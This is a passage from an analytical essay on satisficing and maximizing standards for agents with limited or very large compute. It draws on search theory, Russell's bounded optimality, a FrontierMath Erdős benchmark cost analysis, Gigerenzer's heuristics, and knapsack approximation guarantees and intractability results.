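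The search example suggests that the regress is often harmless in practice. An agent who guesses 0.60 when the right standard is 0.80 loses 0.05, the cost of two and a half looks. Thinking about the standard, or about how to think about it, can't gain her more than that. Thorstad makes a similar point, that the work required grows rapidly with each further level while the benefits soon dwindle. But this only reassures agents whose first guess was decent. An agent who starts with a standard of 0.99 stands to lose about 1.8, and she can't tell whether her guess is decent without some thought.

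Some philosophers have claimed that satisficing ends the regress. Pettit thought the danger of a regress favoured satisficing, since a satisficer simply adopts a standard for what is good enough and starts searching. In a 1983 book that Thorstad discusses, Jon Elster held that an agent should, at some level of deliberation, decide to stop deliberating and act, that she should do so by satisficing, and that this is fully rational.

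Thorstad does not see how satisficing helps. Nothing guarantees that an agent who acts without further deliberation will act well enough. To satisfice, she also needs a level that counts as good enough, an order in which to consider options, and a way of adjusting the level as she learns. She can deliberate about each of these, and people often do. Elster is surely right that everyone has to stop somewhere, and Thorstad agrees. But the advice to stop when things are good enough already assumes we know what makes it rational to stop at one point and not earlier or later.

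The economist Barton Lipman tried following the regress all the way up in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). He began with an apparent inconsistency familiar to economists who model people of limited ability. It seems odd to say that a person can't find the best act and then assume that she finds the best procedure for choosing one. Having her choose the best procedure for choosing a procedure only moves the oddity up a level. Lipman continued the series transfinitely, past every finite level to a further level that takes in all of them, and onwards from there. He argued that the result is a model of how the agent perceives all her options, including every way she has of refining her perceptions. At that point she has nothing left to reconsider, so she must choose the option she perceives to be best.

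This removes the inconsistency, because "best" now means best as far as she can tell, taking into account everything she could do to judge better. But it gives her little guidance. Thorstad doubts that a person with a limited mind really faces a problem with infinitely many levels, and he notes that a rational solution may not exist at the top. He cites Philippe Mongin's 2000 result that, in one such model, a solution exists only if the agent's method of deliberating returns the same act whatever the facts are, which would usually be a very poor method.

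Thorstad's own solution follows from his view that acts and ways of deliberating each have their own maximizing standard. On that view, the agent faces several separate problems, and she can answer one without first answering the others. She also faces only the problems she can do something about. People can choose how to act, how to deliberate and, to some extent, when to trust a quick answer. Hardly anyone can deliberate at will at the twelfth level, and if someone could, the best choice there would probably be to do nothing. Thorstad adds that people handle the upper levels largely by feel. For example, people who feel uneasy about the ten-cent answer to the bat-and-ball problem can respond to that feeling without a theory of how much to check.

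Of the replies, this one gives the most convincing account of what the right standard is. In the search example the standard is 0.80, even if the agent hasn't worked that out or has no time to think about standards at all. Thorstad does not explain how she might come to use it. The best work on that question is in artificial intelligence, where researchers have to write programs that use such a standard.

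### Judging the program from outside

Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating a calculation as one more action that a machine can take, with costs and benefits like any other. Its benefit comes entirely from the chance that it will change what the machine does next:

value of a computation = expected value of the act chosen after it − expected value of the act chosen now − cost of the computation

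The machine should keep calculating as long as some computation has positive value, and then act. The reservation value *r* is a special case of this rule. For an agent holding an option worth *y*, the value of one more look is E[max(X − *y*, 0)] − *c*, which is positive exactly when *y* is below *r*.

The formula also covers the chess player, who learns only part of what she wants to know from each look. Suppose she rates her chance of winning at 0.60 with one move and 0.55 with another. Following the second move further has a one in ten chance of showing that it is worth 0.85, and otherwise it will look slightly worse than before. The calculation is worth 0.1 × (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.025, less the value of the time it takes on her clock. She rates a third move at 0.30, and it could turn out to be worth 0.50 at most. Following that move further isn't worth any time, because she would still play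 the first move whatever she learned.

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, so the regress could arise here too. Russell and Wefald dealt with it by approximation. Their machine estimates the value of each step of calculation as if it were going to act immediately afterwards. In Weitzman's problem this short-sighted comparison gives the right answer about when to stop, but not always about where to look first. It favours starting with alpha, which is worth more on its own, although the company does better to start with omega. In chess it can also get the stopping wrong. Suppose a promising move has two possible refutations, and the player would switch to it only if she had ruled out both. Checking either one alone can't change her choice, so a machine that looks only one step ahead gives each check a value of zero and makes neither.

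Russell and Devika Subramanian went further in 1995 with a standard they called bounded optimality. They asked which program a given machine should run. A program is bounded optimal for a machine, a range of situations and a measure of value if no other program the machine can run would do better on average in those situations. A computer with a fixed memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one must be best.

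This standard stops the regress because the program is judged from outside. The best program might solve the equation for *r* each time, look up a stored number, or use no threshold at all. If it spends time choosing a standard, its score already reflects that time, since the world keeps changing while it runs. It can be the best program without knowing or proving that it is. This makes precise the reply that seemed strongest against Thorstad, that the right act is the one an agent would reach by the best procedure she can carry out.

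Bounded optimality also reduces the problem of how to weigh computation against outcomes. Once the machine is fixed, its computation needs no separate weight. The loss from thinking longer is whatever happens in the meantime, such as the 20 people who go without supplies each hour, and the measure of value already ranks those outcomes. The problem returns when someone has to decide how large a machine to buy, or whether to use it for this problem or another one.

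One objection is that the regress has only moved to the designer, who must now find the best program, and that this may be much harder than any problem the program will face. Russell and Subramanian partly conceded this by defining a looser standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as the best program on hard enough problems. So the designer may also settle for less than the best. But the designer is usually in a much better position to think than the program is, because one choice of standard can serve many decisions. Raising a standard from 0.60 to 0.80 gains only 0.05 per decision, which hardly justifies any extra thought by an agent who decides once. Over a thousand decisions it gains 50, enough to offset 2,500 looks.

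The relief agency plays the designer's role for its coordinators. It can study its records between floods, when an hour of thought delays no deliveries, and find out how often a better plan turned up after the first acceptable one and how many people went without while someone looked for it. If the agency sets the figure that way, a coordinator can follow it in an emergency without a regress, even if she couldn't say why the figure is right. The agency would also have noticed from its records that 500 was too high.

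## What happens to the standard when an agent has very large compute?

The relief agency's threshold of 500 people was too high for a coordinator who needed an hour to evaluate each plan. If she has a computer that evaluates a plan in 36 seconds, the same threshold is too low. Each evaluation now leaves 0.2 people without supplies instead of 20, so her reservation value, the level at which the expected gain from one more evaluation equals the loss from the delay, rises from 300 to 700 − 0.2/0.05 = 696. She would therefore reject the plan that reaches 520 people and keep searching. The computer would get to plan 26, which reaches 700, about fourteen minutes later. The delay would leave about five people without supplies, but the convoy would reach 180 more.

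Faster calculation raises her standard almost to the best result she thinks possible, because she believes that no plan reaches more than 700 people. Without such a limit, the standard can rise much further.

### When looking becomes a hundred times cheaper

In the earlier example, every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely, examining an option reduced the agent's payoff by 0.02, and the right standard was 0.80. If examining an option reduces the payoff by 0.0002 instead, the standard rises to 1 − √(2 × 0.0002) = 0.98. The agent now examines fifty options on average instead of five, but her expected payoff rises by only 0.18, because no option is worth more than 1.

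Now suppose a few options are much better than the rest. In an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the share of options worth more than *x* is e^(−*x*), so about one in fifty is worth more than 3.9 and one in 5,000 more than 8.5. A Pareto distribution, which economists often use to model incomes, has far more extreme values. With a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of 2, the share worth more than *x* is 1/*x*², so one option in a hundred is worth more than 10 and one in a million more than 1,000.

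If each look has cost *c*, the standard *r* satisfies e^(−*r*) = *c* for the exponential values and 1/*r* = *c* for the Pareto values.

| How values are distributed | Standard when a look costs 0.02 | Standard when a look costs 0.0002 | Average number of looks | Total cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 5, rising to 50 | 0.10, falling to 0.01 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 50, rising to 5,000 | 1 in both cases |
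| Pareto, tail exponent 2, minimum 1 | 50 | 5,000 | 2,500, rising to 25 million | 50, rising to 5,000 |

The results differ because the agent's average gain from finding an option above her standard depends on how values are distributed. With evenly spread values, that gain shrinks as the standard approaches 1. With exponential values it is always 1, but options above the standard quickly become rare as the standard rises. With Pareto values it grows with the standard. An option worth more than 50 is worth 100 on average, and one worth more than 5,000 is worth 10,000. When each look costs a hundredth as much, the agent therefore searches for so long that her total search cost is a hundred times higher.

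The standard therefore depends on the rare best options, which she is least likely to have seen. Suppose each look reduces her payoff by 0.0002 and the values are Pareto, but she assumes an exponential distribution with the same mean, which is 2. She will set her standard at about 18 and end up with about 37, when she could have had 5,000. If she learns as she goes, she will notice the mistake, because the best of a thousand options would typically be worth about 40 and she expected about 15. But after a thousand looks, she will still know very little about whether options worth 5,000 exist.

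Aiming too high is just as dangerous. If she thinks each look takes away half as much value as it really does, she will hold out for 10,000, and on average she will lose as much by searching as she gains. If the values were evenly spread, the same mistake would lose her about 0.001.

The number of options also matters. With only 10,000 Pareto options, she would examine them all for a total of 2 and take the best, which would typically be worth about 120. With a standard of 5,000, she would almost never stop before the end.

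Raising the stakes a hundredfold has the same effect as making a look a hundred times cheaper. If every option becomes *k* times as valuable and a look costs the same, the new standard *R* satisfies

*c* = E[max(*k*X − *R*, 0)]

Dividing both sides by *k* gives *c*/*k* = E[max(X − *R*/*k*, 0)], which is the original equation with a smaller cost. If the values run from 0 to 100 and a look still costs 0.02, the agent should hold out for 98. This is why the official with two decisions held out for 3.60 out of 4 on the hostel but only 0.80 out of 1 on the playground. A person working by hand on a decision that affects a million people may have as much reason to search hard as a fast computer ordering someone's lunch.

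### Why large compute still runs out

A computer that checks a billion plans a second can check every combination of 40 yes-or-no choices in about 18 minutes. A computer a million times faster can handle only 60 choices in the same time, because each extra choice doubles the number of plans and a million is about 2²⁰. Checking every plan for Pollock's week of 300 decisions in that time would take another twelve millionfold speedups. The number of possible round trips grows even faster, increasing about 1.4 million times when the number of cities goes from 15 to 20.

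These figures apply to an agent who checks every possibility. Finding the shortest route through 50 cities is easier than Artinger and colleagues suggest when they write that it would mean searching more than 10⁶² routes. In 1954 three mathematicians at the RAND Corporation found the shortest route through 49 American cities, largely by hand, and proved it was the shortest. Their method ruled out most routes without examining them. A better method can therefore solve problems that more compute alone cannot, though nobody has found one that works quickly on every problem of this kind. Sometimes an agent can also prove that a solution is close to the best without finding the best.

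More compute raises an agent's standard only if it lowers the value of compute in its other uses. The official had time for about fifteen looks in total, and a look was worth 0.02 in its best other use. If she has 1,500 looks for the same two decisions, her standards rise to 0.998 and 3.996. But if she also has a hundred times as many decisions of the same kind, each one gets as many looks as before, and her standards stay at 0.80 and 3.60.

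Figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, show how quickly the returns to a larger budget can fall. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their significance and difficulty. Five AI models each had one attempt at every problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. They had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A nearly correct proof earned no credit, so an unsuccessful search stopped only when the budget ran out.

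OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once. The first, fixed-budget run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

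The real contrast is sharper, because the first run cost more than Epoch intended. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered it at a cheaper model's prices. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had used between $545 and $572. The run cost about $37,000 and produced a third solution, which the official score leaves out because it cost $405, over the limit. If the $220,000 includes this run, the first $37,000 or so bought three solutions and the other $180,000 or more bought only two new ones.

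The fourteen successful attempts cost less than $4,600 in total. Nearly all the money went on attempts that found nothing, including 172 attempts on 56 problems that Astra never solved. Nobody knew beforehand which attempts would succeed, so nobody could have paid only for those. Whether the money was worth spending depends on what a solution is worth. Someone who would pay $50,000 for one should have been glad of the first run and stopped there. Epoch was trying to compare models and see how much the results varied, so it did not choose its $300 limit as the best place to stop.

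Five solved problems are too few to predict what the next $200,000 would buy, and the results were soon out of date. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's web page, listed solutions to 17 of the 68 problems. Many came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Other methods could therefore solve some problems on which Astra had failed repeatedly. An agent's own failures may reflect the limits of her method, so they can mislead her about the value of further search.

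### Settling when calculation is cheap

Very large compute removes the chess player's reason for accepting a good-enough option, but not the moderate person's or the basic satisficer's. Other reasons for accepting one depend on delay and missing facts.

More compute shortens a delay only if calculation caused it. The coordinator gained a great deal from a faster computer, but if someone had to drive out for an hour to inspect the roads in each plan, her reservation value would still be 300. Similarly, if a house seller receives one bid a week, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and each week of waiting takes 2 percent off the price she finally receives, she should accept the first bid of about 0.82 or more. Unlimited compute would help her calculate that threshold but would not raise it.

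When facts are missing, a simple rule may do better than an elaborate calculation, even if the calculation takes no time or effort. In *Moral Satisficing*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2010) describes how a calculation that gives the best result when every option, outcome and probability is known can do worse than a simple rule in what he calls a large world, where some of these are unknown.

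His main example is the economist Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel Prize for a method of dividing money among investments to get the best balance of return and risk. When Markowitz invested for his own retirement, he split his money equally. His method needs estimates of each asset's expected return, how much that return varies, and how each pair of assets moves together, which makes 1,325 numbers for 50 assets. An ordinary computer can then find the best portfolio almost instantly, but the estimates come from a limited record. The method puts too much money into assets that happened to do well in that record, whereas an equal split requires no estimates.

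Researchers gave Markowitz's method and several modern variants ten years of stock data, and none consistently did better than the equal split. They calculated that Markowitz's method would need about 250 years of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50. Artinger and colleagues point out that this assumes the same stocks, and the stock market itself, would still exist.

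This happens because prediction errors have two avoidable sources. Bias is the error a rule makes because it has the wrong form, and variance is the error that comes from fitting a rule to one particular sample. A simple rule may have more bias but much less variance. For example, managers in some businesses treat customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for nine months. In three industries, this kind of rule predicted future purchases at least as well as a sophisticated statistical model. Across 60 data sets from many fields, it was the best method, ahead of machine-learning methods that used far more information.

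This is good evidence that saving computation is not the only reason to use simple rules, but weaker evidence for satisficing as Simon described it. Gigerenzer counts as satisficing any method that ignores information and does not optimize, but an equal split involves no search and no aspiration level, as his later review with Artinger and Jacobs acknowledges. The nine-month rule has a threshold, but it is used to make a prediction, not to decide whether an option is good enough.

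The review also describes a study of used-car dealers that better fits Simon's account of how an aspiration level adjusts to experience. Nearly all the dealers start with a high price and lower it at fixed intervals until the car sells. They wait a shorter time before each cut in densely populated areas with more competition, where a car that hasn't sold after a few weeks is probably too expensive. The study shows that the dealers' habits suit their markets, but it doesn't rule out that another method would earn them more.

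Gigerenzer also appeals to an economic result, the theory of the second best. If an ideal solution requires several conditions and one of them cannot hold, meeting more of the others may not bring the agent closer to the best result. He concludes that maximization cannot be the standard to aim for in large worlds. The result counts against copying the maximizer's method as closely as possible, but not against ranking some outcomes as better than others. Gigerenzer himself compares investment rules by how much they earn, and a maximizer who expected the equal split to do best would choose it. Gigerenzer also says that he is not offering a theory of what our moral goals should be.

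He applies this to morality by analogy, and how far the analogy holds depends on how much the options differ. An equal split does well with shares because the differences in their prospects are small compared with the errors in estimating them. If one health programme does a hundred times as much good per dollar as another, even a crude estimate will lead to better results than dividing the money equally.

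The advantage of simple rules also shrinks as information improves. A comparison on 63 data sets found that they were effective when there was little data to learn from and lost their advantage as the data grew. An agent with very large compute could read every available record and test thousands of simple rules on cases she had set aside. That would be a sensible use of compute, although some rules will do well by luck if she tests enough of them on a small record. But she can't get 500 years of prices by calculating faster, so a simple rule may remain her best choice however much compute she has.

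### When there is no best option

With evenly spread values, the standard approaches 1 as the penalty for each look shrinks. With exponential or Pareto values, it rises without limit. If looking carries no penalty and the supply of options is endless, no standard satisfies the equation. Another look is always worth taking, so an agent who follows the rule never stops and never gets anything. If the Pareto tail exponent is 1 or lower, this happens whatever the penalty, because the expected gain from another look is infinite.

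Philosophers have discussed a purer form of this problem, in which the agent doesn't have to search. Tucker calls such cases, which include the genie's offer, Ever Better Situations, because every option is worse than some other. Pollock's 1983 example is a wine that improves forever and belongs to someone who will never die. She would always do better to wait before drinking it, but if she always waits, she never drinks it.

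As Tucker reports the debate, Roy Sorensen holds that when there is no best option, every choice is irrational. Many others, including Pollock, Slote, David Schmidtz and Bruce Langtry, think that a person can rationally pick some arbitrarily high level. Sorensen's conclusion follows if a choice is rational only when no alternative is better. But if a genie will grant any finite amount of well-being, asking for one unit is much sillier than asking for nine million, and calling both requests irrational ignores the difference. Sorensen could reply that irrationality comes in degrees. He would then give the same advice as Pollock, to ask for a great deal, and they would disagree only about whether following it is rational. If a person ought to do only what she can, Pollock has the better description, because nobody can choose the best option when there isn't one.

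The level she picks is still arbitrary, because if she asks for nine million units, she could just as easily have had nine million and one. But the same objection applies to every level, so it gives her no reason to keep raising the number forever. The owner of the wine can see this by comparing plans for her whole life. Planning to drink it after a thousand years is better than always waiting for a better moment, and planning to drink it after a thousand and one is slightly better still. No plan is best, because she could always do slightly better by planning to drink it later, but always waiting is the worst plan because she never drinks it.

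Slote discussed cases like these in 1989, but they don't support basic satisficing, because even a maximizer has to stop somewhere when there is no maximum. If the genie announces that the maximum is nine million and one, the wisher can no longer justify asking for nine million in that way.

An arbitrary stopping point matters much less when a plan's value has an upper limit. Suppose a plan is worth 1 − ½ⁿ after *n* seconds of calculation and waiting costs nothing. There is still no best moment to stop, since another second always improves the plan. But after twenty seconds the plan is within a millionth of its limit, so it hardly matters when the agent acts after that. If the value doubles every second instead, waiting one more second always adds as much as she has gained so far, and nothing in the problem determines when she should stop.

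### Where a non-arbitrary standard comes from

An agent with very large compute has a non-arbitrary standard if two conditions hold. First, examining another option must involve a loss whose size she doesn't choose, such as a delay or the use of compute that would do good elsewhere. Second, as her standard rises, the expected gain from examining another option must eventually fall below that loss. Having more compute doesn't by itself make either condition fail. If there are so few options that she can examine them all with negligible loss, she doesn't need a standard and should take the best.

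The number she arrives at is only as good as the figures she uses. Simon pointed out that a house seller would need almost complete information about future offers to work out the ideal price to accept. An agent can sometimes do without the odds. Suppose she sees applicants one at a time in random order, can't go back to any of them, and knows only how each compares with those before. To have the best chance of choosing the very best, she should pass over about the first 37 percent and then take the first who is better than all of them. Artinger and colleagues describe this as a satisficing strategy, because the best of the early applicants serves as the aspiration level. But the rule assumes that only the very best will do. If she wants the highest expected value instead, she should start choosing sooner.

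A consequentialist with very large compute can still rank outcomes badly. If a relief agency counts the people its convoys reach but not whether they receive what they need, a computer that checks every plan in a second will find the one that reaches the most people, even if that plan brings blankets to a town that has run out of water.

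## Can an agent know it is close to the best without finding the best?

The relief agency's standard was a number of people, so a coordinator could check one plan against it without knowing anything about the others. Slote also suggested that good enough might be a percentage of the best the agent could achieve. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, instead uses a percentage of the largest improvement the agent could make.

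Pettit objects to comparative standards because an agent has to know the best option before she can tell how close she is to it. The objection also applies to standards set as a percentage of the best. An agent using one would do all the maximizer's work and get a worse outcome, so the standard would be useless to an agent with limited compute.

In some cases, an agent can't know it is close to the best without finding the best. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, imagines someone at a salad bar who can judge any salad instantly but can't predict how a combination will taste from its ingredients. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and trying them all at one a second would take 34 years. Until then, a salad she hasn't tried could be far better than any she has.

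An agent can sometimes work out a ceiling, a value that no option can exceed, with much less effort than it would take to find the best option. If her option reaches 90 percent of the ceiling, it reaches at least 90 percent of the best. A proof that a solution is within a stated factor of the best one is called an approximation guarantee. Pettit, by contrast, assumed that an agent would have to find the best option to learn how good it is.

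### Loading a helicopter

Suppose a relief helicopter can carry 50 kilograms and the agency has three sealed packages. One weighs 10 kilograms and would help 60 people, one weighs 20 and would help 100, and one weighs 30 and would help 120. The figures come from a standard exercise, the knapsack problem, which the University of Otago's *Greedy vs dynamic algorithms* presents as a thief filling a bag.

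A quick method is to load the packages that help the most people per kilogram first. The three packages help 6, 5 and 4 people per kilogram, so the crew loads the two lighter ones. These help 160 people and leave 20 kilograms of capacity, too little for the third package.

We can find a ceiling by supposing that the crew could split packages. They would fill the last 20 kilograms with two-thirds of the third package, which would help another 80 people and bring the total to 240. No load of whole packages can do better. A crew that can split packages can still choose any load of whole ones, so its best result is at least as good. It does best by taking the most valuable kilograms first, because in any other full load it could swap a less valuable kilogram for a more valuable one left behind. Ruzzo (2000) begins his proof in *The Fraction Knapsack Problem* the same way, by showing that some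 best load takes as much as possible of the item with the most value per unit of weight.

The crew therefore knows that helping 160 people is at least two-thirds of the best they could do. If they swap the lightest package for the heaviest, they help 220, which is at least 91.6 percent of the best.

| Load | People helped | Share of the ceiling (240) | Share of the best load (220) |
|---|---|---|---|
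| 10 kg and 20 kg | 160 | 67% | 73% |
| 10 kg and 30 kg | 180 | 75% | 82% |
| 20 kg and 30 kg | 220 | 92% | 100% |

With three packages, the crew could try every load, and Washington State University gives 220 as the best answer in its version of the exercise. With fifty packages there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, but computing the ceiling still takes only fifty divisions, a sort and one pass down the list. The ceiling is easier to compute because it comes from a version of the problem in which packages can be split. Notes from the University of Waterloo describe the version with whole items as NP-hard and the version with fractions as solvable by this simple rule. A fast method for solving an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including many that people have tried and failed to solve quickly for decades. Most computer scientists believe no such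 method exists, though nobody has proved it.

The last column shows that the guarantee understates how close a load is to the best. The crew with the best load knows only that it has at least 91.6 percent of the best, so if its standard were 95 percent, it would keep looking for a better load that doesn't exist. It can avoid this by splitting the possible loads into two groups and calculating a lower ceiling. Loads without the 30-kilogram package help at most 160 people. Loads with it have 20 kilograms left, which the crew could fill with the lightest package and half of the other, for a total of 230. The new ceiling is therefore 230, and 220 meets the 95 percent standard. Splitting the second group again, by whether the load includes the 20-kilogram package, gives maximums of 220 and 180, so 220 is the best. Each split takes more calculation, and in a bad case the number of splits grows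 exponentially with the number of packages.

### How close is close enough?

Stenseke sets approximation aside in his analysis because a proven distance from the best can still be very large, and someone would have to say what distance is acceptable. He adds that calling a worse act "permissible" doesn't help, because the threshold for permissibility would need the same justification.

This is a serious problem for a basic satisficer, but an agent who is only short of compute has an answer. If the crew has a load that helps 220 people and knows the ceiling is 240, more searching can help at most 20 more. If another round of calculation would delay the flight and leave more than 20 people without help, the crew should take off. With the load that helps 160, the possible gain is 80, so the same delay might be worthwhile. The reservation value in the earlier search examples depended on the odds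 of finding something better, which the agent may not know. A ceiling can sometimes show that the agent should stop searching without those odds. But when the delay would leave fewer than 20 people without help, the crew needs the odds again, because a gain of 20 may be very unlikely.

The crew used the size of the gap here, not the percentage. A load that is 92 percent as good as possible is fine if the other 8 percent is a few people and searching is slow, but much less so if it is a million people and a computer could search for a better load overnight.

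### Guarantees that come with a method

The 91.6 percent figure applies to one load, and the crew could calculate it only after seeing the packages. An agency might also want a guarantee about its method that holds for any set of packages. Loading by value per kilogram offers no such guarantee. If a 1-kilogram package helps 10 people and a 50-kilogram package helps 450, the method loads the small one, has no room for the other, and helps 10 people instead of 450.

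The crew can fix this by loading in order until a package doesn't fit, then comparing that load with the package that didn't fit and taking whichever helps more people. This assumes that every package would fit on its own. The ceiling is the load plus part of that package, so it can't be more than the two added together. The better of the two is therefore at least half the ceiling, and so at least half as good as the best possible load. The agency can prove this once and give the method to every crew.

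A guarantee of half the best result is poor when lives depend on the load, but more compute can improve it. The University of Otago describes an exact method for whole-number weights. It fills in a table with a row for each package and a column for each kilogram of capacity, which takes only 150 entries for the three packages. A similar table can record the lightest load that helps each possible number of people, and rounding the numbers of people makes that table smaller.

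Suppose there are fifty packages, and the one that helps the most people would help 100,000. Rounding each figure down to a multiple of 100 loses fewer than 100 people per package, so the chosen load falls short of the best by fewer than 5,000 people. The best load helps at least 100,000, since the crew could fly that one package alone, so the chosen load is at least 95 percent as good as the best. Rounding down to a multiple of 20 instead raises this to 99 percent and makes the table five times as large. For this problem, an agent with more compute can set itself a higher percentage and know that it has met it.

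### Problems without a useful guarantee

A salesman who wants a short round trip through many cities can easily find one at most twice as long as the shortest, provided that going directly between two cities is never longer than going through another. He starts with the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities, which is easy to find. The best round trip can't be shorter than this network, because removing one leg of the trip leaves roads that still connect every city. Travelling each road in the network twice takes him through every city and back to the start, and skipping cities he has already visited never makes the trip longer.

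If the numbers are prices, and a direct ticket may cost far more than two connecting ones, no fast method can guarantee a trip within any fixed factor of the cheapest unless every problem in that huge family has a fast solution. To see why, suppose only some pairs of towns on a map have a direct road. Deciding whether a round trip can visit every town once using only direct roads is itself one of the hard problems. Suppose also that every direct road is priced at 1 and every missing road at more than a thousand times the number of towns. A method that always came within a factor of a thousand of the cheapest trip would find one without missing roads whenever one existed, and so would solve the hard problem.

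The salesman knows the length of each leg, but a consequentialist also has to predict what her acts will lead to. Stenseke lists results that suggest this makes the problem harder. In general, it is intractable to work out the probability of an event in a network of causes, or to find the most probable explanation for what one has observed, either exactly or approximately. He concludes that approximate solutions are out of reach for many of the moral problems he surveys.

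These worst-case results mean that no fast method works on every input. A particular agent may only ever meet easy inputs, but an agent who relies on that expects to do well and has no guarantee of it.

### When settling is as hard as maximizing

Simon's satisficer doesn't need to know how good the best option could be, only to find one that reaches her aspiration level. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) argue in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* that this is often no easier than maximizing, and criticise researchers, including Gigerenzer, who assume without proof that it is easier.

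Van Rooij and colleagues use an example from logic that can be restated as a planner's problem. The planner has a large number of yes-or-no choices to make and a list of requests. Each request names a few of the choices, and she satisfies it if at least one of them goes the way the request specifies. Finding choices that satisfy as many requests as possible is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that the problem is still intractable in general if she settles for satisfying some number of requests that she picks herself.

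If an agent could quickly tell, for any level of value, whether some option reaches it, she could find the value of the best option by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. If that value is a whole number between 0 and a million, twenty questions are enough. So if finding the best option's value is hard, it must also be hard for a satisficer to tell whether any option is good enough, at least for some levels.

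Low standards can be easy to meet. For any set of answers to the planner's choices, every request is satisfied either by that set or by its exact opposite, so one of the two satisfies at least half the requests. If each request names three different choices, flipping a coin for every choice satisfies seven-eighths of the requests on average, and a slightly more careful method always satisfies at least that many. In 2001 the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that, unless the hard problems all have fast solutions, no fast method can guarantee any fixed margin above seven-eighths, even when all the requests could be satisfied together. The planner can therefore easily meet a standard of 87 percent, but under the same assumption no fast method can guarantee 88 percent.

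Computational satisficing saves compute only if it lowers the standard enough to make the problem easy, and how low that is depends on the problem. Sometimes even the highest standard is easy to handle. When each request names at most two choices, the planner can quickly tell whether she can satisfy all of them. If she can't, satisfying as many as possible is hard, although van Rooij and colleagues note that meeting a fairly low aspiration level is then tractable.

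Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues argue that explaining how people manage by appeal to good rules of thumb, acquired through evolution or experience, only moves the difficulty, because evolution would then have had to solve the intractable problem of finding the right rules. They make this argument against three proposals, including one on which the mind is a toolbox of simple rules.

An option that is close to the best in value may look nothing like it. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that for many NP-hard problems, no fast method can always return an answer that differs from the best in only a fixed number of places. If one could, the agent could quickly find the best answer by trying every small change to the one returned. So even when an agent has a guarantee that her option is close to the best in value, she can't conclude from it that she did roughly what a perfect agent would have done.

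### Ten steps at 90 percent

An agent who once accepts an option worth 90 percent of the best loses a tenth of the value. If she does so repeatedly, the total loss depends on how the choices combine. Ten separate deliveries to ten towns, each reaching 90 percent of the people it could have, together reach 90 percent. But if one shipment passes through ten depots, and each sends on 90 percent of what it could have, about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) arrives.

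| Steps that multiply | Result if each is 90% as good as possible | Result if each is 99% as good as possible | What each step needs for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 99.8% |

Every depot met the standard, yet the shipment as a whole is far below it. This is a reason to apply the standard to the whole plan instead of to each act. An agent who allows a 10 percent loss overall can also take that loss where it saves the most work, by getting nine steps exactly right and accepting 90 percent on the step that is hardest to calculate.

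Plans are much harder to evaluate than acts, though. Stenseke compares a machine that chooses one act with a machine that chooses a plan, assuming that both can look up the value of anything they consider. With ten possible acts, the first machine needs ten look-ups. The second has 1,023 plans to consider if it can combine acts, and 9,864,100 if their order also matters. An agent may be able to check each step well but not the whole plan. She then has to set a stricter standard for each step, as in the last column.

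A third option is to apply the standard to a policy. The agency needs to prove only once that a rule always secures at least half the best load, because that guarantee is a property of the method. But if crews used the rule at each of several stages whose results multiply, the losses would still compound. It makes sense to apply the standard to the largest stretch of activity for which the agent can find a ceiling, and to divide the allowed tolerance among its parts.

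### Moral choices

The helicopter crew knew the packages, the number of people each would help, and how to add those numbers up. In most moral choices, the agent lacks at least one of these kinds of knowledge.

A percentage depends on where the count starts. Suppose 10,000 people in the region will be safe whatever the crew does. If the outcome is the total number of safe people, the ceiling is 10,240, and leaving the helicopter on the ground achieves 97.7 percent of it. Hurka's version avoids this by counting only the improvement, but the result still depends on whether we count the people helped or the people left without help. By the number helped, the load that helps 160 people is 73 percent as good as the best load. But the three packages could have helped 280 people if all of them had fitted, so the best load leaves 60 without help and this one leaves 120, which is twice as many. The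 gap between the two loads is 60 people either way, which is another reason for a consequentialist to use the gap.

The ceiling of 240 also relied on adding up the benefits of separate packages. If two packages would help some of the same people, their combined benefit is lower than the sum, and 240 is still a valid ceiling. But if one package holds water containers and another holds purifying tablets, and each is nearly useless alone, the two together may be worth far more than the sum, in which case the ceiling fails, as it does for salads.

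Errors in the figures weaken the guarantee too. If each estimate could be 10 percent too high or too low, the 220 might really be 198 and the ceiling 264, so the crew could be sure only of getting at least 75 percent of the best possible result.

Stenseke assumes that moral problems have clearly defined starting conditions and goals, and defends this by saying that real problems are at least as rich as these simplified ones. The hardness results therefore plausibly carry over to real problems, though those may also contain patterns that make them easier than the worst case. The guarantees carry over less well, because each depends on a particular structure that someone has to find in the problem. They suit a charity dividing a budget among programmes it has already measured better than a person deciding whether to report a friend.

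A ceiling applies only to the options the agent has described. The crew with 220 people on its list is within 20 of the best load for its own helicopter, but there may be a second helicopter at the next airfield that it hasn't considered.

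## How do good-enough standards relate to maximizing expected value?

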